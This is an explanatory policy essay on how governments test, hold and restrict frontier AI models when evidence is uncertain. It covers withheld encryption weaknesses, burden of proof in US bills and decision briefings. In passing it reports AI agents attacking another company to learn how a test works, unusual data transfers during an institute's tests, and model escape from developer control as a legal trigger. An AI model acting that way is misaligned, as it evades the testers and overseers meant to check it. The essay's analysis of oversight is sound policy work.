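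Only a few officials could check this. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that Britain's cyber agency, briefed by the US, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use, but saw no immediate threat. On December 2, before the companies' announcement, the NSA had urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum standards.

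| Audience | Lattice papers | Withheld weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Outside cryptographers | Could check the proofs, test the limits of the attack and try to improve it | Could only judge whether the companies and agencies were believable |
| Officials with a briefing | Could compare their view with that of outside experts | Could confirm the finding and warn sensitive networks, with few people to catch a mistake |
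| Governments without a briefing | Could ask their own cryptographers | Had to rely on the American and British statements |
| Banks and hospitals | Could carry on moving to the new standards | Had a reason to move faster, but couldn't tell which systems to replace first |
| Attackers | Got a method that doesn't break the main standards | Learned that weaknesses exist, and roughly where to look |

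Not naming the algorithms slows down the organizations that need to replace them. Suppose a bank has 400 systems that use older cryptography and can replace 20 a month. Replacing them all would take 20 months. If the bank knew which 60 used an affected algorithm, it could replace those in the first three months.

Rumours can also spread when officials say nothing. Bitcoin's price fell sharply, and the public learned only from a Financial Times report, described in Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026), that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. If that report is right, an official statement saying so would have spared many people some worry, though each algorithm that officials rule out makes it easier for attackers to guess which ones are weak.

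Despite these costs, the companies were probably right to treat the two findings differently. The published attack didn't break the standards people were moving to. The withheld methods concern systems that people use today and may need years to replace, so publishing them immediately would have helped attackers before it helped defenders.

The secret may not last long, however. Two companies found weaknesses separately, so a third could too, and Chinese developers are only some months behind. Attackers can also record encrypted messages now and read them once they have a method. The case for secrecy therefore depends on using the delay to move to the new standards. Both companies plan to finish their own move in the first half of 2027.

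The two disclosures also complemented each other. A bank told to abandon its old cryptography quickly had more reason to trust the replacement because outside experts had just examined a serious attack on lattice systems and found that the main standards withstood it.

### Options between publishing and withholding

Under De Mooy's proposal, officials would publish what triggers a review and keep their tests classified. For example, they could announce that they will review any model that can take over a defended company network unaided for less than $1,000 of computing. The design of the test network would stay secret, but a developer could build its own network, test its model on it, and get a fair idea of whether the model would be reviewed.

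Some developers would aim to stay just below the threshold. Officials could discourage this by reserving the right to review any model that comes close. They would also have to update the threshold often, since GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on AISI's hardest network had already fallen to $168. This option reveals very little and should probably come first.

Cleared outside experts from federally funded research centres could check the classified benchmark for faults. In the example at the start of this section, increasing the number of qualified readers from five to 20 raises the chance of finding a fault from 23% to 64%. The public would still have to trust these experts, but the experts could publish a sentence saying whether they agreed with the NSA's decision, without giving reasons. They would be most useful if they could also report disagreements directly to Congress.

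The Federation of American Scientists also proposes that NIST write public criteria for trusted partners, based on an organisation's function. A company that runs part of the power grid could then qualify because of its work, and would have grounds to complain if a similar company got access and it didn't.

**Regular statistics.** De Mooy proposes yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long each review took and how it ended, plus a prompt public notice whenever a review leads to a restriction. If officials failed to report, they would have to notify an inspector general or Congress. The public could use the figures to check whether reviews often overran, but could learn little about the quality of the reviews, because 12 passes out of 12 could mean that the models were safe or that the test was easy.

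Quarterly figures would also be better than annual ones, because OpenAI released GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra within about five months. There are so few developers that readers could often guess which company each figure referred to, but that would do little harm, since OpenAI has already discussed its own reviews in public.

**Delayed publication.** Security researchers commonly give a software maker around 90 days to repair a flaw before they describe it publicly. The AI Security Institute published much sooner when its own tests went wrong in July. According to its *Incident Report*, staff noticed unusual data transfers on July 28, contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, and published a full technical report on August 4. A week was enough because nobody outside the institute had to repair anything first.

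The withheld cryptographic methods need to stay secret for much longer. To reduce the risk that they are never published, officials should set a release date and require somebody to justify each extension. The companies could also publish a digital fingerprint of their sealed reports now, which is a short code calculated from a document that changes if even one letter of the document changes. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about the methods, but when the reports came out, anyone could use it to check that nobody had rewritten them.

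**Testing that keeps data confidential.** Sometimes a government won't show a developer its test questions and the developer won't hand over its model. They can still run the test in a secure enclave, a sealed area in some processors that even the machine's owner can't look into. Both sides first inspect the testing program and agree on what it may output. The government then loads its encrypted questions, and the developer loads its encrypted model. The enclave unlocks both, runs the test and releases only the agreed result, such as a score.

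This works for a fixed list of questions about, say, biological weapons, but much less well for a cyber range, where testers need to read what the model did, improve their tools and try again. Outsiders who see only a score also can't spot a badly designed question. And researchers have repeatedly found flaws in secure enclaves, so a developer may hesitate to trust one with a model worth billions of dollars.

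An enclave could still make it easier for allies to share tests. Britain could run classified American questions on a model without seeing them, or let the US run British ones. But the developer has to agree to load its model, and better technology won't help if the US government asks it not to.

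## Acting on incomplete evidence

Even officials who can see all the evidence on a model rarely have as much as they would like. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which AI systems gain abilities quickly but evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. Putting off the decision doesn't avoid the dilemma, because in most countries a developer can release its model unless somebody stops it.

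### Should evidence come before regulation?

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, an earlier AI safety bill, and wrote that the state's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". The same year, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* that governments should require strong evidence of the underlying risks before adopting a policy that commits them heavily.

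The best argument for this view is that a bad rule is hard to get rid of. Companies build compliance departments around it, officials defend it, and legislators move on to other subjects. If a 2023 law had banned every model trained with more than a fixed amount of compute, it would now block many harmless models and miss some dangerous ones trained with less.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper et al., 2025) argues that the available evidence is biased towards inaction. Companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Some harms are hard to measure in a laboratory, and others come without warning, as when the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 after nine successful missions. AI companies also fund or employ many of the researchers who would have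 to find the evidence. If regulation has to wait for proof, companies have an incentive to prevent anyone from collecting it.

Casper and colleagues compare the calls for more evidence with those that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries once used to delay regulation. They add that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors, including a vice-president at Meta, had industry ties that it didn't list. The article later acknowledged that some authors had other affiliations, but didn't name them. The undisclosed ties are a good reason to read the article carefully, but they don't refute its argument. The tobacco comparison also has a weakness, because the mistake there was to ignore strong evidence, which is different from declining to act on weak evidence. When a doctor told Congress in 1965 to wait for better evidence, the US Surgeon General had already reported that smoking caused lung cancer.

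The two sides disagree less about what to do next. Casper and colleagues distinguish rules that limit what a company may do from rules that make it document, test or report what it does. A ban on a food ingredient is an example of the first type, and a required nutrition label is an example of the second. Poor evidence can be a reason to postpone limits, but it is a reason to require documentation, testing and reporting sooner. The 2024 article also called for incident reporting and testing, though it didn't give regulators a specific role in either.

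A year later, Bommasani was a lead writer of the California report on frontier AI, which recommended laws that generate evidence. Medicine can often require randomised trials, but the science of testing AI is much less mature, so Bommasani and colleagues also counted simulations, modelling and the history of other technologies as evidence. Newsom then signed SB 53, the kind of law that both sides could support, exactly a year after the veto.

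A reporting law doesn't settle how much evidence is enough to act on. A legislature could spend one year collecting reports and the next asking for better ones. California seems to be avoiding this. Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* describes new state recommendations that would let California order the shutdown of a model in an emergency and cap the computing power a company devotes to automated AI research. The legislature returns on December 7. But as far as the public record shows, the incidents that prompted these proposals came to light through the companies' own announcements and outside researchers, not through reports under SB 53.

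### What "best available" means in law

For decades, American environmental agencies have had to make decisions with poor data. Under the Endangered Species Act of 1973, the government must decide whether to protect a species "solely on the basis of the best scientific and commercial data available". The Act allows about a year for each of the two main stages of the decision. If experts disagree substantially about the data, officials can extend the final stage by up to six months.

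*Southwest Center for Biological Diversity v. Babbitt*, a federal appeals court decision from 2000, illustrates the standard. Environmental groups wanted protection for the Queen Charlotte goshawk, a hawk from the old forests of southeast Alaska. The Fish and Wildlife Service had refused, although nobody had a reliable count of the birds. A lower court ordered the Service to count them. The appeals court overturned that order because the Act requires officials to use the available data but does not require new studies. Officials may not, however, disregard available evidence that is better than what they rely on.

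If a similar standard applied to AI, a developer could not defeat a restriction just by showing that a better test was possible. But an agency could use the same standard to defend doing nothing, as the Service did with the goshawk, because the standard covers which evidence officials use but not what they should do when that evidence is inconclusive. In 2023 the same appeals court ruled, in a case about lobster fishing and endangered whales, that an agency can't fill gaps in the data by assuming the worst. So a "best available" clause in an AI law would probably not let officials block a model merely because nobody had shown it to be safe, and Congress would have to give them that power separately.

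The goshawk rule would also need to change to suit AI. Counting hawks across a huge forest takes years, so it was reasonable to excuse the Service from doing it, but testers can sometimes check overnight whether other models match a reported jailbreak. An AI law should therefore require officials to run any affordable test they can finish before the deadline, and to ask the developer for the data it already holds.

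### How sure officials need to be

A measure is worth imposing when the chance of danger is above a threshold, which officials can find by dividing the measure's cost by the loss it would prevent. In the earlier example, the restriction cost 60 and would prevent a loss of 1,000, so the threshold was 6%. A two-week hold that costs 5 and would prevent a loss of 200, perhaps because hospitals use the time to fix their most exposed systems, has a threshold of 2.5%.

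| Chance that the model is dangerous | Average gain from a two-week hold | Average gain from a restriction | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −3 | −50 | Release |
| 4% | 3 | −20 | Hold |
| 6.5% | 8 | 5 | Hold |
| 10% | 15 | 40 | Restrict |

At 6.5%, the restriction is better than doing nothing, but the hold is better still. The restriction becomes the best choice only above about 6.9%.

Officials need less evidence for a short, reversible step, partly because a mistake does less harm and partly because the step gives testers time to work. If a model has a 4% chance of being dangerous, releasing it has an expected loss of 40, and holding it for two weeks before release reduces this only to 37. But testers could use the two weeks to run the test from the earlier example, which catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. If officials then restrict the model only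 if the test flags it, the expected loss falls to about 19. With the test, a hold is worth imposing when the chance of danger is above about 1.4%, so officials who order a hold should have a test ready to start.

Each successive hold needs more evidence than the last, because the early ones provide most of the benefit. Hospitals will probably fix their worst weaknesses in the first two weeks and less important ones later. If each hold prevents half as much loss as the one before, the evidence threshold rises quickly.

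| Hold | Cost | Loss prevented if the model is dangerous | Chance of danger that justifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 200 | 2.5% |
| Second | 5 | 100 | 5% |
| Third | 5 | 50 | 10% |
| Fourth | 5 | 25 | 20% |

If officials renew a hold 11 times, the total cost reaches 60, the same as a full restriction, and they may never have had the evidence to justify one. Costs also add up across models. Holding 20 new models for two weeks each costs 100, but if only one model in 100 is dangerous, the holds prevent an average loss of only 40.

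Some model releases are also easier to reverse than others. If a developer runs the model on its own servers and officials can have it withdrawn at the first sign of trouble, they might limit the loss from a dangerous model to 400. A restriction that costs 60 then makes sense only if the probability that the model is dangerous is above 15%. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model, so the threshold stays at 6%, and the same evidence could justify restricting an open-weight model but not a hosted one.

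Real officials won't know that a loss would be 1,000, but they only need a rough ratio of the harm the model could do to the harm from restricting it. If they think the chance of danger is about 5%, they should restrict the model if the first harm would be more than 20 times the second. People who can't agree on the size of either harm may still agree that the ratio is far above 20.

The rule works badly for tiny chances of enormous losses. If the possible loss is a million, a restriction that costs 60 is worth imposing whenever the probability of that loss is above 0.006%, and almost any vague worry could meet that threshold. Nobody can tell a chance of 0.006% from one ten times smaller. For such risks, officials should ask for a specific explanation of how the harm could happen, which testers can check, and begin with a cheap step. The case for a high standard of evidence is strongest when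 a restriction is costly and permanent and nobody can estimate the probability of the harm it is meant to prevent.

### Who has to prove what

These thresholds matter only if the law lets officials use them. Several proposals in Congress, none of which has become law, would let them do so to very different degrees because they assign the burden of proof differently.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main bills. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would do the testing. The developer would carry the burden of proof, so the model would stay unreleased if officials weren't convinced.

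Under the SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal or external use. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The sponsors say the draft's emergency power is for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). That power would apply almost immediately, but most of the other provisions would take 18 months to start.

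The FRONTIER Act puts more of the burden on the government. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the July version would have let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, which still includes a power to block dangerous models but sets no binding federal safety standards.

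The draft bill Anthropic circulated in the autumn demands the most from officials. According to BusinessToday's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from cyberattacks, biological weapons or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could halt a model on its own. Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) adds that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators.

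The next table gives the likely result of the same evidence under each proposal. The percentages come from the earlier example, in which a developer and evaluators disagree about whether a new model crosses a biological danger threshold.

| Evidence before release | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, once fully in force | FRONTIER Act, July version | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has tested the model properly | No release | No release | Release | Release |
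| The developer and one evaluator disagree (48%) | Probably no release | Depends on the safety standard | Probably release | Release |
| A second, independent evaluator confirms the danger (87%), but officials know of no planned attack | No release | No release | Depends on the meaning of "imminent" | Probably release |
| Officials also learn that a group plans to use the model to kill hundreds of people | No release | No release | Suspension | Suspension, if a judge agrees in time |

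The first row shows the effect of the burden of proof most clearly. If nobody has evidence, the side with the burden loses. The MONITOR Act therefore gives developers a reason to produce good tests quickly. Under Anthropic's draft, developers could benefit from a shortage of evidence, although the draft does require independent evaluations and incident reports.

The legal requirement that a danger be "imminent" causes another difficulty. A capability evaluation can show that a model would help someone make a biological weapon, but not that anyone is about to try. That requires intelligence about people, which may arrive too late or not at all.

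A strict standard can also increase expected losses. Suppose a judge reads it as requiring danger to be more likely than not. If the probability of danger were 48%, the judge would allow the model's release, and the expected loss would be 480, compared with 60 for a restriction.

The best argument for involving a court is that officials forced two models offline in June without giving Anthropic written evidence, which a judge would have asked for. Hashim sees the draft as Anthropic's attempt to protect itself after a capricious executive branch had targeted it. That explains Anthropic's interest, but a smaller developer without political connections in Washington would need the same protection even more.

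Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, objects that the judge would have to consider the harm that a blocking order causes to the developer, users and the public, but not the harm from leaving the model available. In the numerical example, the judge would count the 60 and ignore the 1,000. The objection is slightly overstated, because the judge would first have to find a danger of mass casualties or enormous damage. But after that finding, the only considerations the draft lists are reasons not to block the model.

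A compromise could borrow from ordinary court procedure. In urgent cases, a US federal judge can issue a temporary order before hearing the other side. The order lasts at most 14 days, and the judge can normally extend it once, for the same period. An AI law could let officials impose a two-week hold on their own authority if they had modest written evidence, then require them to convince a judge if they wanted a longer restriction. Officials would then need stronger evidence for more burdensome measures, as they should.

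Anthropic's position has shifted. After the backlash, the company said it would revise the part of the draft that overrides state laws because the wording was "not precise enough". On November 30 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline that included safety testing with government authority to block unsafe models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. The outline is not a bill, and who carries the burden will depend on the details of that authority.

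Definitions can also exclude relevant evidence. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. Two members of the House introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers systems offered to third parties, and incidents outside structured testing. The Hugging Face attack began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to it.

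Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but President Trump prefers "self-policing" by the industry, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives the Democrats' majorities as at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so the Democrats would need up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to join them.

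### Why good evidence may not count

Even with a clear legal standard, decision-makers may never use the testers' findings. CAISI's tests had little influence on the June shutdown, although its head reportedly received a briefing on what Anthropic's model could do. Transformer reports that nobody in the federal government or at the developers has to listen to CAISI. The decision came out of a struggle among people with access to the president, including David Sacks, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, the Treasury Secretary and several business leaders. CAISI also had only a marginal role in the decisions to delay and then approve GPT-5.6.

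AISI has no regulatory powers either, but Transformer finds that it has more influence across its government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. In September 2025, AISI gained an interim director who had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency. AISI also works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre, so the people who could warn hospitals about the Zero Energy result already understood the test.

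Influence that depends on personal connections can disappear when somebody changes jobs. Close ties to a prime minister could also make it awkward to report a finding that embarrasses the government. CAISI would gain more lasting protection if Congress wrote its duties into law. The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, describes a plan to authorise $100 million a year for the centre, more than six times its current funding. The money would pay for more tests but wouldn't ensure that officials read the results.

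A simple remedy would be to require the official who makes the decision to state in writing what the testers found and whether the decision follows their advice. The official could overrule the testers, for example because of an intelligence report they hadn't seen, but would have to explain why. Congress or an inspector general could read the statement later, even if it was secret. If the statement doesn't mention the tests, or the tests finished after the decision, the testers probably had no influence on it.

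Evidence can also get lost between offices. According to a Politico report that Transformer cites, seven officials from the Treasury, Commerce and the White House took part in the first discussions of Mythos. If a test result passes through five offices, and each office has an 80% chance of passing on the result's main caveat, the caveat has a 33% chance of reaching the minister. Testers should therefore send their own summary directly to the decision-maker.

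New laws could make this worse. The Kill Switch Act would give shutdown powers to Homeland Security, another bill would assign reviews to the NSA, and the three main bills would put a regulator in the Commerce Department. If Congress passed several of them without naming a lead agency, one office could approve a model and another could order its shutdown the next day. Authority over AI is also divided within Congress. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the Great American AI Act would have gone to as many as eight House committees as a single bill, so its drafters split it into 11. Lau and colleagues cite a report that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a single panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions.

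Lobbyists usually reach the top of government faster than testers do. A chief executive can call a Treasury Secretary, while a CAISI researcher sends a report up through several managers. The call may be informative, since the company knows best what a two-week hold would cost it. But the official should ask for the claim in writing and let the testers respond before the deadline. If a decision changes after a company's call and nobody can name any new evidence, the company's influence probably explains the change.

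### A one-page briefing

A minister with an hour to spare won't read a 60-page evaluation. A one-page briefing can include everything the minister needs to decide, as in this invented example about a model that may be able to break into hospital networks. The briefing's figures come from the example of a two-week hold.

| Line | Example |
|---|---|
| Decision and deadline | Whether the developer may release the model on Monday. The minister must decide by 5 pm on Friday. |
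| Judgement | There is about a 4% chance that the model is dangerous. |
| Main evidence | One evaluator broke into a copy of a hospital network in 2 of 10 attempts. The developer's own tests found no such ability. Government testers have not yet repeated either result. |
| Interests | The developer loses sales if the release slips. The evaluator depends on the developer for future access. |
| Dissent | The developer puts the chance below 1%, because the evaluator's network lacked common defences. |
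| What could change the judgement | A government test would take ten days. A flag would raise the chance to about 25%, and a pass would lower it to about 1%. |
| Options and expected losses | Release now: 40. Two-week hold with the test: 19. Restriction: 60. |
| Recommendation | Hold for two weeks and run the test. |
| If nobody decides | The hold starts at 5 pm on Friday and ends after 14 days. |

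The line on options is the hardest to write honestly, because an official who wants a restriction could raise the estimated loss until the restriction looks justified. The briefing should therefore use costs and losses that departments agreed on before the model arrived, and explain any changes to them.

Officials can also agree on their responses in advance. People bargain less over a rule when they don't yet know which company it will affect.

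| Finding | Agreed response | Deadline | If nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| A credible written warning arrives | Government testers try to reproduce it and compare the model with existing tools | Start within 24 hours | Testers start anyway |
| Testers reproduce it, and existing tools can't match the result | Two-week hold | 48 hours after the result | The hold starts and ends after 14 days |
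| A second, independent test confirms the danger | Restriction, with review by a judge | Before the hold ends | The hold continues for 14 more days, then ends |
| The second test finds no danger | Release | Two days after the result | The developer may release the model |

Officials could depart from the table if they explained why in writing. They would sometimes need to, because the table would not cover every case. For example, nobody in 2024 would have included a row for AI agents that attack another company to find out how a test works.

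The default outcome matters most when people are busy or can't agree. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a bill that would give the NSA 30 days to review a model before release, with a possible 30-day extension. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. This protects developers from indefinite delay, but an understaffed agency could fall behind and let a dangerous model through.

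The MONITOR Act's approval requirement has the opposite effect, because a model can't be released until officials act. Delay then hurts developers and their customers but not the agency. The agreed responses reduce both problems by basing the default on the latest test result. A warning that nobody has reproduced doesn't stop a release, so a rival can't block a model just by reporting a danger. Once government testers have reproduced the danger, the release is put on hold even if the minister does nothing. The hold expires after two weeks, or four if a second test confirms the danger, so somebody still has to make a decision before then.

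Someone also has to carry out the default, so the plan should name the official who sends the order, a deputy, and a contact at each developer who can switch off a model at night. The government and the developers should rehearse the plan at least once a year, preferably without warning on a Friday evening, because Anthropic received the June directive at that time.
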